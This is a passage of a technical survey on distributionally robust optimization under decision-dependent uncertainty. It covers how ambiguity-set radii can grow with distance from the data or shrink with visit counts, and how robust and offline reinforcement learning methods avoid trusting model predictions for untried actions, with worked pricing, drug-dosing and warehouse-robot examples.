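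Suppose that the true cost, unlike the predicted one, starts to rise at x = 4 and reaches 12 at x = 10. With k = 0.5, the planner chooses 10, expecting a cost of at most 3.5, and incurs 12. With k = 1.5, it chooses 4 and incurs 6, which is below the worst-case cost of 6.5. The set at x = 10 still does not contain the truth, since its worst case is only 9.5, but it is wide enough that the planner avoids that action. But a planner who cannot tell in advance which action the calculation will select still has reason to want the set to contain the truth at every action.

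If the trend does continue, the cautious planner incurs an avoidable loss of 6. The right slope depends on how quickly the truth can depart from the model outside the data, and the penalty formula does not determine that rate.

### Outcomes that the model rules out

With KL divergence, enlarging the radius ρ may not help. As the landslide example showed, if the nominal distribution P̂ gives an outcome zero probability, so does every candidate distribution Q in the set KL(Q‖P̂) ≤ ρ, however large ρ is.

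For the road with a 10% chance of a 10-hour delay, the worst distribution a KL set can contain is one in which that delay happens every day. Its divergence from the nominal distribution is ln(1/0.1), or about 2.3. Raising ρ beyond 2.3 therefore changes nothing, and the worst-case expected delay stays at 10 hours. This defeats the purpose of making the radius grow with unfamiliarity, which was to make up for what the model has missed.

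Total variation and Wasserstein balls can include distributions in which the landslide can happen, so widening them does help. With a total variation radius of τ(x), the worst-case cost is at most the nominal cost plus τ(x) times the difference between the highest and lowest possible costs, so the planner has to know the highest possible cost. In a Wasserstein ball, the probability of the 100-hour landslide can reach roughly ε(x)/100, which is 2% for a familiar road with a radius of 2 hours and 20% for an unfamiliar one with a radius of 20 hours.

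The Wasserstein and total variation distances are both earth mover's distances, the class that Noyan and colleagues use. An earth mover's distance assigns a penalty to moving a unit of probability from one outcome to another, and equals the smallest total penalty for turning one distribution into the other. It is the Wasserstein distance if the penalty is the distance between the outcomes, and total variation if the penalty is 1 for any move. The planner can choose the penalty to fit the problem, for instance by setting a low penalty for moving probability to outcomes that the model is known to overlook.

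None of this helps if the planner's list of outcomes leaves out the landslide. The main results of Luo and Mehrotra assume a fixed, finite list of scenarios. An action can remove a scenario from the list by giving it zero probability, but it cannot add one. The 2019 review by Rahimian and Mehrotra describes discrete decision-dependent Wasserstein sets, where only the probabilities are uncertain, and continuous ones, where the outcomes are uncertain too. If the list holds only the recorded delays of 0 and 10 hours, a discrete Wasserstein set excludes the landslide, just as a KL set does. Luo and Mehrotra treat continuous outcomes in an appendix, for Wasserstein and Kolmogorov–Smirnov sets.

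A planner who prefers KL divergence can give every conceivable outcome a small probability in the nominal distribution. The smaller that probability is, the larger the radius must be to include distributions in which the outcome is likely. If the nominal probability of a landslide is 0.001, the set needs a radius of about 0.88 to include a distribution with a 20% chance of one. If the nominal probability is one in a million, the radius has to be 2.26. The required radius therefore depends heavily on a probability for which the planner has no data. World models that predict a normal distribution have a similar problem. They give every range of outcomes some probability, but the probability of an event 20 standard deviations above the mean is so small that including a distribution with a 20% chance of it would require a radius of about 40.

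Swapping the two distributions also removes the limit. Under KL(P̂‖Q), a distribution that moves 20% of the probability to a landslide has a divergence of −ln(0.8), or about 0.22, even if the model gives landslides zero probability. The order of the arguments therefore determines whether widening the set can ever bring in an event that the model omits.

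## Setting the radius by distance from the data

One way to derive the radius is to assume that a small change in the action causes only a small change in the true distribution of outcomes. The outcomes recorded for one action then limit what the distribution can be for a nearby action, and the limit loosens with distance.

### Three errors that add up

Qu and colleagues start from records of a finite number of actions, such as the prices that a shop has charged. Take any action x, and let x₀ be the nearest recorded action, at a distance d(x). The Wasserstein distance obeys the triangle inequality, which means that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. The error of the nominal distribution at x is therefore at most the length of this route:

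nominal at x → nominal at x₀ → truth at x₀ → truth at x.

The first step is the interpolation error, which is how much the nominal distribution changes between x₀ and x. It is at most c₁ × d(x) for some constant c₁. The second is the sampling error s, which arises because the planner has limited observations at x₀. The third is the change in the true distribution between x₀ and x. The planner has to assume that this change is at most c₂ × d(x) for some Lipschitz constant c₂.

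Suppose the shop has charged 8, 9 and 10 euros, with mean demands of 110, 100 and 90. The simplest nominal distribution reuses the demand records from the nearest price, which makes c₁ zero. Suppose also that the sampling error is 2 units of demand and the shop assumes c₂ = 12 units per euro. The error is then at most 2 + 12 × 0.5 = 8 at 9.50 euros and 2 + 12 × 5 = 62 at 15 euros. If the true mean demand at 15 euros is 40, the nominal mean of 90 is off by 50, which is within the bound.

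The published radius has the same ingredients:

r = (c₁ + c₂) × D + (b/c₄)^(1/k).

D is the largest distance from any permitted action to its nearest recorded one, and k is the number of dimensions of the outcome. The second term bounds the sampling error. Its constant c₄ comes from a theorem on how fast samples approach their underlying distribution. With m recorded actions and n observations of each, b = ln(m × c₃/β)/n, which shrinks as n grows. Here c₃ is another constant, and β is the probability of failure that the planner accepts.

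The proof that these sets contain the truth at every action at once divides β among the m recorded actions, because only the bounds there can fail by chance. The bounds on the first and third steps of the route always hold under the Lipschitz assumption.

### A separate radius for each action

This radius is the same for every action, but the proof needs D only to replace d(x) by something larger. Keeping d(x) gives

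ε(x) = (c₁ + c₂) × d(x) + s,

with the same probability of containment. Qu and colleagues do not state this version, but it follows from their proof. The proof also allows s to be the sampling error at the nearest recorded action alone, so well-recorded prices can have smaller sets.

The two versions can lead to different decisions. If the shop may charge anything from 8 to 15 euros, D is 5 and the single radius is 62. The table shows expected revenue in euros.

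| Price | Nominal revenue | Worst case, radius 62 everywhere | Worst case, radius ε(x) | True revenue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 880 | 384 | 864 | 880 |
| 9 | 900 | 342 | 882 | 900 |
| 10 | 900 | 280 | 880 | 900 |
| 15 | 1,350 | 420 | 420 | 600 |

With the single radius, the shop charges 15 euros and earns 600, whereas with ε(x) it charges 9 euros and earns 900. Containment holds in both cases, but the single radius is so wide at familiar prices that the shop gains nothing from knowing them well.

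The nominal revenue at 15 euros is high partly because Qu and colleagues use a weighted average of the recorded distributions as the nominal distribution. This average cannot continue a trend, and its mean demand cannot fall below 90. The triangle inequality also applies to a world model that extrapolates. In the machine example from the previous section, the predicted cost fell by 1 unit per step beyond the last recorded setting, so c₁ = 1. If the true cost rises by 1 unit per step, c₂ must be at least 1. With c₂ = 1, the rule gives the radius a slope of 2. At the far end of the range the radius is 12.5, just enough to cover the gap of 12 between the predicted and true costs.

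This also addresses the concern that a more optimistic model needs a radius that grows faster with distance. For each unit the action moves away from the data, a change in the predicted distribution can lower the predicted cost by at most L × c₁, while the penalty grows by L × (c₁ + c₂). The planner can get c₁ from the model and has to assume a value only for c₂.

Data can show that c₂ is too small, but not that it is large enough. A fall in demand of 10 units per euro between recorded prices rules out c₂ = 5, but it doesn't show how demand behaves above 10 euros. If a competitor sells the same product for 12 euros, demand might drop by 60 units once the shop's price passes that point. With c₂ = 12, the sets just above 12 euros would then not contain the true distribution of demand. A much larger c₂ would cover the drop, but it would also rule out many harmless new prices. The rule replaces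 a guess about the radius at every action with a guess about one rate of change, which someone who knows the market may be able to judge.

### Why bad predictions elsewhere do no harm

Suppose that every set contains the truth. Let x̂ be the action with the lowest worst-case cost, and let x* be any other action that we want to compare it with. Then

true cost of x̂ ≤ worst-case cost of x̂ ≤ worst-case cost of x* ≤ true cost of x* + 2L × ε(x*).

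The first inequality holds because the ambiguity set at x̂ contains the true distribution, and the second holds because x̂ minimizes the worst-case cost. For the third, the worst distribution for x* and the true one both lie within ε(x*) of the nominal distribution, so they are at most 2ε(x*) apart. The cost of x* therefore differs between them by at most 2L × ε(x*), where L is the Lipschitz constant of that cost.

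The planner's loss relative to x* therefore depends only on the radius at x*. The model may be badly wrong about a price of 15 euros without weakening the comparison with 9 euros, as long as the set at 15 euros contains the truth. At 9 euros, each unit of demand is worth 9 euros and the radius is 2, so the shop earns at most 2 × 9 × 2 = 36 euros less than it would at that price. With a radius of 62 everywhere, the same calculation gives a maximum loss of 1,116 euros, more than the whole revenue.

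The guarantee is most useful when the data cover at least one good action well. If the best action lies far from the data, its radius is large, and the bound permits a large loss relative to that action. The planner still has a good guarantee relative to the best of the recorded actions.

With a constant radius, this argument gives the performance theorem of Qu and colleagues, which they illustrate with a simulated pricing problem. A firm sets prices between 0 and 1 for three periods, and mean demand falls as the average price rises. With a radius of 1.5, revenue was close to the best possible and changed little with the number of observations. With 15 observations at each recorded price vector, revenue also stayed stable as the radius grew, and the theorem's bounds held over a wide range of radii. Qu and colleagues chose these radii by hand, so the experiment does not show whether their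 formula gives a usable radius. The bounds were also very loose. At a radius of 1.5, the theorem allows a shortfall of 3, while the demand formula implies a best expected revenue of at most about 2.5.

### Containment at every action at once

The argument above assumes that the ambiguity set at the action x̂ contains the truth. Because the optimizer uses the data to choose x̂, it is not enough for each set individually to contain the truth with high probability.

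In the earlier example, 100 actions each have a true cost of 0, and their predicted costs have independent errors with standard deviation 1. Adding a margin of 1.64 to a prediction gives a worst-case cost that exceeds the true cost with probability 95%, for any action chosen before seeing the predictions. But the optimizer picks the action with the lowest prediction, which is −2.5 on average, so that action's worst-case cost averages about −0.9. The true cost of the chosen action is higher than its worst-case cost 99.4% of the time.

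Covering all 100 actions at once with probability 95% takes a margin of about 3.3, and covering 1,000 takes about 3.9. Because the margin grows slowly with the number of actions, covering them all at once is practical. The comparator x* needs no such correction if the planner fixes it without looking at the data. The truly best action also needs none, because it does not depend on sampling errors.

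When actions are continuous, there are infinitely many sets to cover, so the planner needs an assumption that relates neighbouring actions. Qu and colleagues use a Lipschitz condition with constant c₂, so their proof has to control chance errors only at the recorded actions.

### Sparse data and distant data as separate penalties

The idea of penalizing distance from the data is older than this work on ambiguity sets. Bertsimas and McCord (2018), in *Optimization over Continuous and Multi-dimensional Decisions with Observational Data*, add it directly to the objective. They consider a planner who knows something about the case at hand, such as a patient's age and weight, and has records of past cases, the actions taken in them and the outcomes. The planner minimizes

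predicted cost + λ₁ × √V + λ₂ × B.

The predicted cost is a weighted average of the recorded costs, with weights wᵢ that add up to 1. V is the variance of that average, which is the sum of wᵢ² times the variance of recorded cost i. B is the sum of wᵢ times the distance from recorded case i to the new case and action. The second and third terms correspond to the sampling error and the distance term in ε(x).

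A regression tree shows why the planner needs both the variance and B. The tree sorts past cases into groups and predicts the average outcome of the group a new case falls into. Suppose one group covers all weekly doses of a drug above 50 mg, but contains only 25 similar patients who took about 55 mg. The tree makes the same prediction, with the same variance, for 55 mg and for 90 mg. Only B distinguishes the two doses, because it grows as the dose moves away from 55 mg.

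Their first theorem bounds the model's optimism at all actions at once. With probability at least 1 − δ,

true cost − predicted cost ≤ 4 ln(K/δ)/(3γ) + 2√(V × ln(K/δ)) + L × B.

Here γ limits the influence of any one record, since no weight may exceed 1/γ, and L limits how fast the expected cost changes with the case and the action. K is roughly the number of separate actions that the proof has to check, so ln K is the price of covering them all. The second theorem sets λ₁ = 2√(ln(2K/δ)) and λ₂ = L, and bounds how much more the chosen action costs than the best one:

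loss ≤ 2 ln(2K/δ)/γ + 4√(V* × ln(2K/δ)) + 2L × B*.

V* and B* are the values at the best action. As in the comparison with x* above, the quality of predictions at other actions does not matter.

The theorems assume that past decision-makers based their actions only on recorded information. If doctors gave higher doses to patients who looked frail, and nobody recorded frailty, the predictions can be wrong even at the most common doses. V and B would not reveal the problem, because the data at those doses are neither sparse nor distant.

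In the 2018 experiments, the penalties helped modestly. One experiment used records of 5,410 patients on warfarin, a blood thinner whose right dose varies widely between people. The records include each patient's best dose, so Bertsimas and McCord could simulate doctors who prescribe by body mass index and see noisy responses, and could check the doses each method recommended. With 4,000 training patients, the penalties reduced the mean squared error of the dose by 2.2% for a regression tree, 8.6% for a random forest (an average of many trees) and 0.5% for a linear method called the lasso. The tree's gain was largest with few training patients. In a simulated shop with five products and 2,000 records, the penalized random forest earned $270 more on average than the unpenalized one.

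These figures do not isolate the value of the distance term. Bertsimas and McCord left it out of the lasso runs to simplify the computation, and the reported gains for the other methods combine both penalties. They chose the penalty weights using a second model rather than deriving them from the theorems. This model, trained on held-out data, estimated the outcomes of actions that had not been taken, so it also had to extrapolate and may have made the same errors as the first. In the warfarin problem, however, the exact weights mattered little, since every combination they tried except one extreme choice beat the unpenalized forest.

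The warfarin problem also shows how much depends on how the planner measures distance. Each patient has 99 recorded characteristics, scaled to count equally. If these were independent with a standard deviation of 1, two random patients would typically be about 14 units apart. Moving the dose three standard deviations away from the data would raise the distance only to about 14.4, so an extreme dose would look almost as familiar as an ordinary one. Dropping irrelevant characteristics or giving the dose more weight would fix this, but the planner has to know which differences matter. For a distance to be suitable, the true distribution must change at a limited rate in every direction, and in directions without data that is as hard to check as c₂.

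### Outcomes with many dimensions

A different difficulty affects the sampling error s. When the outcome has k dimensions, and k is at least 3, the bound on s shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/k). Halving it takes 8 times as many observations for three dimensions and 1,024 times as many for ten. (For one dimension, s shrinks like 1/√n, although the exponent 1/k in the formula of Qu and colleagues would suggest 1/n.)

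Kannan, Bayraksan and Luedtke (2020), in *Residuals-based distributionally robust optimization with covariate information*, point out that this rate cannot improve in general. They add that a planner needs to know only the expected costs of the available decisions, not the whole distribution, and that other researchers have shown a radius of order 1/√n is then enough under certain conditions. Those conditions exclude some problems of interest and can be difficult to verify.

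Sometimes the planner can avoid the problem by reducing the outcome to one number. In *Joint Planning and Operations of Wind Power under Decision-dependent Uncertainty*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) decide how many turbines to build at each of several sites. The wind at each site is uncertain, but operating costs depend on total output, and the load on each power line depends on a weighted sum of the outputs. They build a separate Wasserstein set for each sum, with a radius proportional to the sum's estimated standard deviation and to 1/√n, regardless of the number of sites.

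The radius depends on the decision because fluctuations at different sites partly cancel. If output per turbine has a standard deviation of 1 at each of two uncorrelated sites, ten turbines at one site give a total standard deviation of 10, while five at each give about 7.1. Spreading the turbines thus shrinks the radius by 29% because total output varies less. The amount of data plays no part, since every site has the same number of observations. The model also assumes that output is proportional to the number of turbines, so it has no counterpart to the unknown rate c₂.

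The proof covers any one plan chosen in advance. As the 100-action example showed, it does not automatically cover the plan the optimizer picks, so a guarantee for that plan would need a further argument.

### Radii from prediction errors

Distance from the data can overstate how uncertain a prediction is. If demand is a straight line in price, a regression on prices from 8 to 10 euros may predict demand at 15 euros quite well. Kannan and colleagues replace the distance term in the radius with a bound on the regression's error, and keep the usual sampling term. The bound can vary with the covariates, which are facts the planner observes before deciding, such as the season or recent web searches. The nominal distribution is the regression's prediction plus its past errors. The proof again uses the triangle inequality.

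The optimizer does not choose the season, so containment for the observed covariates is enough. If the regression also took the action as an input, the planner would need containment for all actions at once. Kannan and colleagues prove containment for all covariates at once, but their proof relies on a bound on the regression's largest error anywhere. That bound makes the radius constant, as the worst gap D did for Qu and colleagues.

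The constants in these bounds are unknown, so in practice Kannan and colleagues choose the radius by cross-validation, testing candidate radii on held-out data. To choose a separate radius for each value of the covariates, they need outcomes at that value. The records rarely contain these, so they simulate those outcomes with a second regression, much as Bertsimas and McCord do. If the true relationship does not have the assumed form, both regressions can make the same error, and more data do not remove it.

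A planner who has faced many similar problems can learn the radius from them. *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets for Data-Driven Decision Making* (Guo, 2026) trains one model to predict the nominal distribution for a task and another to predict the radius, then corrects the radius by conformal calibration. For tasks with a known true distribution, such as simulated ones, the method subtracts the predicted radius from the radius needed to contain that distribution. With 99 such tasks and a target of 95%, it sorts these differences and adds the 95th smallest to every new prediction. If the new task comes from the same source as the old ones, the set contains the true distribution with probability at least 95%. The method uses the same set for every action within a task, so it shows how well a learned radius carries over to new conditions, but not how it would rank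 familiar and unfamiliar actions.

In Guo's experiments, calibration worked under familiar conditions but often failed under unfamiliar ones. The table shows the percentage of 1,000 test tasks per condition in which the set contained the true distribution, based on a numerical approximation of the Wasserstein distance. The target was 95%.

| Method | Familiar range | Unseen low values | Unseen high values | Wrong model |
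| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Centre predicted from covariates, calibrated radius | 94.7% | 91.0% | 76.2% | 19.4% |
| The same with an extra safety margin | 99.1% | 97.6% | 95.6% | 33.2% |
| Centre that ignores covariates, calibrated radius | 95.3% | 95.5% | 95.5% | 68.9% |

The extra margin restored containment at unseen values but not when the model was wrong. The centre that ignored the covariates was more reliable than the more sophisticated one, and its decisions were slightly better on average.

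Sets that contained the true distribution more often did not necessarily lead to better decisions. In 25,000 newsvendor tasks, the calibrated sets, which used a learned centre, contained it 95.5% of the time, against 91.1% for sets centred on the empirical distribution. Yet the average loss relative to the best order was 1.22 with the learned centre and 0.68 with the empirical one. In this problem the radius adds the same penalty to every order, so the learned radius could not make up for the worse centre.

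Guo also tested radii that adapt over time, on a sequence of 1,500 steps with an abrupt change in conditions. A radius adjusted as results came in covered the truth at 94.9% of the steps, compared with 59.3% for a radius calibrated once. The adjustment depends on observed outcomes, so it cannot set the radius for an action that nobody has yet taken.

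## Radii from visit counts in sequential decisions

With a Lipschitz assumption, a planner can set the radius from the distance between prices. Rooms in a building or moves in a game often have no such distance, since adjacent doors may lead to very different places. If there are finitely many states and actions, the planner can instead count how often each action was taken in each state in the records, and use a smaller radius where the count is higher.

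### Robust Markov decision processes

A Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard model of sequential decisions. At each step the planner observes a state s, takes an action a and receives a reward r(s, a), here between 0 and 1. The next state follows a distribution p(s, a) that depends only on s and a. The planner looks for a policy with a high expected total reward, discounted by a factor γ per step. The value V(s) is this expected total when the process starts in s.

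A robust MDP replaces each p(s, a) with an ambiguity set P(s, a). The objective is a policy's worst-case value, the lowest expected total reward under any transition model that the sets allow. Researchers often picture an adversary who picks this model. The sets are rectangular if the adversary can choose from each one independently, as a point in a rectangle can combine any allowed x-coordinate with any allowed y-coordinate.

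Rectangularity makes the problem tractable. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) shows that the adversary then faces an ordinary MDP whose actions are choices of distribution, so standard algorithms find the worst case. When constraints link different states, even evaluating one fixed policy can be NP-hard, so no fast general algorithm is known or expected. One proof uses a traveller who moves at random among n towns along one-way roads and earns 1 for every step spent in the home town. The adversary sets the probabilities, but those of leaving each town must add up to 1, and so must those of entering it. The adversary minimizes the reward by keeping the traveller away from home for as long as possible. The total reward can fall to 1/(1 − γ^n) only if some round trip visits every town exactly once, and deciding whether such a trip exists is a classic NP-hard problem.

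The drawback of rectangularity is that the sets can include combinations the planner knows are impossible. In another of Grand-Clément's examples, one of two actions leads to a good state with a reward of 1 and the other leads to a bad state with no reward, but the planner doesn't know which is which. After each visit, the process returns to the start. With γ = 0.9, choosing at random every time earns 2.4 in total. A policy that remembers the result of its first choice and picks the good action from then on earns 4.3. But if each action has its own ambiguity set, the adversary can make both actions lead to the bad state, so every policy has a worst-case value of 0.

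### Robust value iteration

With one set per state-action pair, the planner can compute the best worst-case policy by repeating a single update:

V(s) ← max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ × min over q in P(s, a) of Σ q(s′)V(s′) ].

The steps are as follows.

1. Estimate the rewards and the nominal distributions from the records, and set a radius for each pair.
2. Start with V(s) = 0 for every state.
3. For each pair, find the distribution in P(s, a) that gives the next state the lowest expected value.
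4. Multiply that expected value by γ and add the reward. The result is the worst-case value of taking a in s.
5. Set V(s) to the highest of these results over all actions.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until the values stop changing, then choose the action with the highest result in each state.

Step 3 is easy for a total variation set of radius R. The planner sorts the states by value, removes up to R of the probability from the most valuable successors and gives it to the least valuable state. Each round multiplies the remaining error in V by at most γ, so with γ = 0.9, 66 rounds are enough to bring an error of 10 below 0.01.

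### A radius from counts

Wang and Zou (2023), in *Achieving the Asymptotically Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning*, use this method when the planner has a fixed set of records and cannot experiment. The nominal distribution for a pair is the share of its recorded visits that led to each next state. Let N(s, a) be the number of those visits, S the number of states, A the number of actions and δ the accepted probability of failure. The total variation radius is

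R(s, a) = min{1, √(S × ln(SA/δ) / (8N(s, a)))}.

With probability at least 1 − δ, every set contains its true distribution at once, so no policy's worst-case value exceeds its true value.

For S = 10, A = 4 and δ = 0.05, the radius is about 0.09 after 1,000 visits and 0.29 after 100. With 8 or fewer visits it is 1, so the set contains every distribution. Halving the radius takes four times as many visits. The formula includes the factor S because the set has to limit the error in the probability of every possible event, and ten states form 2^10 events.

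*Beyond Confidence Regions* (Petrik and Russell, 2019) gives a more common radius for the sum of absolute differences (twice the total variation distance), which comes to 0.08 and 0.26 in the same two cases. With the same A and δ but seven states or fewer, Wang and Zou's radius is smaller than this standard one, and a planner should then prefer the standard one.

### An untried door

Suppose a warehouse robot starts at a dock and has to reach a packing station, where it earns 1 per step. If it breaks down, it earns nothing from then on. There are ten states: the dock, the station, breakdown and seven other locations. The robot has four possible moves at the dock, none of which earns an immediate reward. One is to go through a door it has never tried, which a world model built from the floor plan predicts will lead straight to the station. With γ = 0.9, the moves compare as follows.

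| Move | Times tried | Reached the station | Radius | Nominal value | Worst-case value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main aisle | 1,000 | 900 | 0.09 | 8.1 | 4.0 |
| Side aisle | 100 | 95 | 0.29 | 8.6 | 3.3 |
| Ramp | 5 | 5 | 1 | 9.0 | 0 |
| Door | 0 | – | 1 | 9.0 | 0 |

A planner that relies on the nominal values takes the ramp or the door, the two moves with the least evidence behind them, while the robust planner takes the main aisle. The prediction for the door doesn't affect the door's worst-case value, because a set of radius 1 contains every distribution wherever it is centred.

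This holds beyond the example. Wang and Zou assume a reward of 0, the lowest possible, for any untried state-action pair, so the pair's worst-case value is γ times the lowest value of any state. If that lowest value is positive, the untried action is worth less than the worst state and cannot be the best choice anywhere. If it is 0, the untried action can at most tie for best. The radius therefore nearly bans untried actions, even without an explicit rule.

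The worst-case values in the table are low even for the main aisle, mainly because of the breakdowns allowed at the station. The records contain 1,000 steps of work there without a breakdown, yet a radius of 0.09 allows a breakdown in 9% of steps. The worst-case value of the station is therefore 1/(1 − 0.9 × 0.909), or about 5.5, instead of 10. If the robot did break down in 9% of steps, the chance of 1,000 steps without a breakdown would be about 2 in 10^42.

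### A smaller set that may miss the truth

To guarantee containment, the set has to cover errors in every direction. Value iteration needs only one number from each set, the expected value of the next state, and an average of that kind can be accurate long before the whole distribution is. Wang and Zou therefore propose a second set, based on the chi-square divergence,

χ²(q‖p̂) = Σ (q(s′) − p̂(s′))² / p̂(s′),

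where p̂ is the nominal distribution. Its radius is 48 × ln(4SAN/((1 − γ)δ)) / N(s, a), where N is the total number of recorded transitions. It has no factor S outside the logarithm. The worst-case expected value of the next state is at least the nominal one minus √(radius × variance), where the variance measures how much the values of the recorded successors differ. If they are all worth the same, there is no penalty.

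The proof shows that, with enough data, the worst-case value over this set can exceed the true value only slightly, even if the set does not contain the true distribution.

Wang and Zou describe the chi-square set as a subset of the total variation set, but with their constants, the general bounds establish this only when there are several hundred states. In the warehouse, with 10,000 recorded transitions, the chi-square set lets the main aisle's success rate fall from 90% to 61%, while the total variation set lets it fall only to 81%. The advantage of the chi-square set is that its data requirement grows slowly.

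### How much data the guarantees require

Both guarantees compare the chosen policy with another one, the comparator, and as in the previous section they depend on how well the data cover it. The concentrability coefficient measures this:

C = max over s, a of min{d(s, a), 1/S} / μ(s, a).

Here d(s, a) is the discounted share of time the comparator spends on the pair, and μ(s, a) is the pair's share of the data. Suppose that main-aisle trips, working steps and steps spent broken down each make up a tenth of the 10,000 records. The comparator that takes the main aisle spends 81% of its discounted time at the station, but the limit 1/S caps this share at 10%, so C is 1. For the side aisle, with 1% of the records, C is 10, and for the ramp it is 200. For the door C is infinite, so there is no guarantee relative to a policy that uses the door.

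Leaving out constants and logarithms, the number of transitions that keeps the loss relative to the comparator below ε is:

| Set | Transitions required | If S doubles | If the effective horizon doubles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total variation | S²C / ((1 − γ)⁴ε²) | 4 times as many | 16 times as many |
| Chi-square, after the burn-in | SC / ((1 − γ)³ε²) | twice as many | 8 times as many |

In 2021, Rashidinejad and colleagues proved a lower bound implying that no method can improve on the second rate in general. However, the constants make these results a poor guide to how much data to collect. For the warehouse with C = 1, the published total variation bound requires about 640 million transitions to guarantee a loss of at most 1, which is a tenth of the highest possible value.

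The second rate applies only once the data exceed a minimum, the burn-in, of order

1 / ((1 − γ) × S × C × μ_min²),

where μ_min is the share of the rarest pair that occurs in the data at all. In the warehouse that is the ramp, with 5 records in 10,000, and the burn-in is about 4 million transitions, again up to a constant. Deleting the ramp's five records would reduce it to about 10,000, if the side aisle were then the rarest pair. A few stray trials of an action can therefore weaken this guarantee, and a planner may do better to treat such an action as untried.

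In 2023, Wang and Zou tested their method on a random MDP with 30 states and 20 actions and on a 4 × 4 grid. Over ten runs, it found the best policy with less data than planning on the nominal model, which sometimes produced a worse policy. It performed about as well as an established method that subtracts a penalty from the reward of rarely visited state-action pairs. The two methods are closely related because the gap between the nominal and worst-case expected values in each update also acts as a penalty.

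### Successors that never appeared

A chi-square set of any radius, like a KL set, excludes next states missing from the pair's records, because the divergence has p̂(s′) in its denominator. Wang and Zou's formula for the worst case also involves only recorded successors. All five trips up the ramp ended at the station, so the chi-square set contains only the distribution that reaches the station with certainty, as it would after a single successful trip. The ramp's worst-case value is therefore 9.0, against 5.5 for the main aisle and 2.5 for the side aisle, so the planner sends the robot up the ramp.

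If the ramp fails half the time, it still has a 1 in 32 chance of five successes in a row. Its true value would then be 4.5, while the main aisle is worth 8.1 if its recorded success rate is accurate.

This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the burn-in requires far more data than the warehouse has. Once every recorded pair has many visits, any successor still missing from the records is probably rare, and a rare event has little effect on an expected value. After 1,000 steps without a breakdown, a breakdown rate of 0.3% is still plausible, which would lower the station's value only from 10 to 9.7. But that 0.3% may matter to a planner with a strict safety limit, and the chi-square set gives a breakdown zero probability.

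### Bayesian sets

A planner with prior knowledge can avoid both the 9% and the zero. Petrik and Russell start from a prior distribution over the unknown transition probabilities and update it with the data. They draw many samples from the updated distribution, take their mean as the nominal distribution and choose the smallest radius that leaves out less than a fraction δ/(SA) of the samples. Dividing δ by SA makes the sets hold for all state-action pairs at once.

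Suppose the planner knows that each move from the dock, and each step of work, ends either at the station or in a breakdown, and initially considers every breakdown probability equally likely. With δ = 0.05 and 40 pairs, the worst-case breakdown rate at the station is 0.7%. The worst-case values are 9.4 for the station, 7.4 for the main aisle, 7.2 for the side aisle, 2.8 for the ramp and almost zero for the door. The ranking follows the evidence, and the planner gives up much less value than with the total variation sets.

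The improvement depends on the prior. The 95% probability now refers to the planner's beliefs given the data, and a prior that rules out a breakdown would exclude it from the sets however few times the robot had tried the ramp. Without specific knowledge, the planner can use a prior that works like one extra recorded visit to each of the ten states, which gives every successor a positive probability.

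Petrik and Russell also argue that requiring the sets to contain the true transition probabilities is stricter than a planner needs, since the guarantee then covers every policy and every possible value function at once. Their algorithm, RSVF, starts with a few candidate value functions and builds sets just large enough to give safe estimates for them. It then solves the robust MDP, adds the resulting value function to the candidates and repeats until the estimate for the latest solution is also safe. The final sets may not contain the true probabilities with high probability, but the reported value is still a lower bound with the chosen confidence.

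*Optimizing Norm-Bounded Weighted Ambiguity Sets for Robust MDPs* (Russel, Behzadian and Petrik, 2019) shows how much the construction matters on RiverSwim, a standard test problem. The return that could be guaranteed with 95% confidence was 490 for the standard count-based set and 2,278 for the Bayesian one. Reshaping the sets so that errors in the probabilities of states with extreme values counted more towards the distance raised the guarantees to 655 for the count-based set and 21,591 for the Bayesian one. Two other count-based versions also gave exactly 490, which suggests that those sets were too wide to be useful for planning.

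### One budget for all pairs

Rectangular sets allow the estimate for every state-action pair to be as wrong as possible at once, which is very unlikely if the errors come from independent samples. Uehara and Sun (2021), in *Pessimistic Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning under Partial Coverage*, instead set a single limit on the combined error. Their set contains the transition models whose squared total variation distance from the estimated model, averaged over the recorded pairs, is at most ξ.

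Suppose a plan passes through ten state-action pairs with 100 visits each. Separate ambiguity sets let all ten distributions be off by 0.29 at once. If a shared budget instead lets one distribution be off by 0.29 only when the others are exactly right, all ten can be off by only 0.09 each, which makes the worst case for the whole plan much milder.

The shared budget is less cautious only in some respects. The adversary can use all of it on one pair, and ξ has to be large enough to cover the combined error of all pairs if the set is to contain the true distributions. For problems with a finite table of states and actions, Uehara and Sun's guarantee requires A times as much data as Wang and Zou's total variation guarantee. Pairs without data do not enter the average, so the adversary can choose their distributions freely unless something else restricts them.

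That restriction can come from the list of candidate models. If the planner knows that the true model is on the list, the loss depends on the logarithm of the list's length and on a different concentrability coefficient, which compares a wrong model's error along the comparator's path with its error on the data. Suppose all candidates agree that two doors of the same make behave alike. Records of one door then also provide evidence about the other, so the coefficient can be finite for a policy that uses an untried door. If the true model isn't on the list, the guarantee fails.

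Uehara and Sun give a second version that keeps every model that makes the records nearly as likely as the best-fitting model does. If the threshold is a twentieth as likely, then for the station (1 − b)^1000 must be at least 0.05, so the breakdown rate b can be at most 0.3%. For the ramp, the limit on the failure rate is 45%, and for the door there is no limit. These limits apply when all the other pairs fit perfectly, and the theorem allows a larger drop in likelihood. The set widens where data are scarce without a separate radius for each pair, and it allows successors that don't appear in the records.

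The drawback of a shared budget is that it breaks rectangularity, which can make the problem NP-hard. Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes*, offer a partial way around this by identifying a class of shared-budget sets that avoids the hardness. They decompose each set into infinitely many rectangular ones and use its structure to evaluate a given policy's worst case much faster than brute force.

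Li, Kuhn and Sutter (2025), in *Towards Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning*, accept the computational hardness so that they can be no more cautious than the data require. They seek a high long-run average reward using a single continuous run of states and actions generated by an unknown policy. They use a divergence to measure how surprising the observed frequencies would be under each candidate model, and keep the models for which it is below a threshold ρ. The probability that a policy does worse than its estimate then falls exponentially at rate ρ as the run gets longer, and no other estimator with this property is less conservative. The divergence takes the observed frequencies as its first argument and the candidate model as its second, so the models they keep can include successors that never appeared in the data. Their method for finding the worst case takes time exponential in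 the number of states and actions, but it was still practical on standard test problems.

### Fixed radii in recent work

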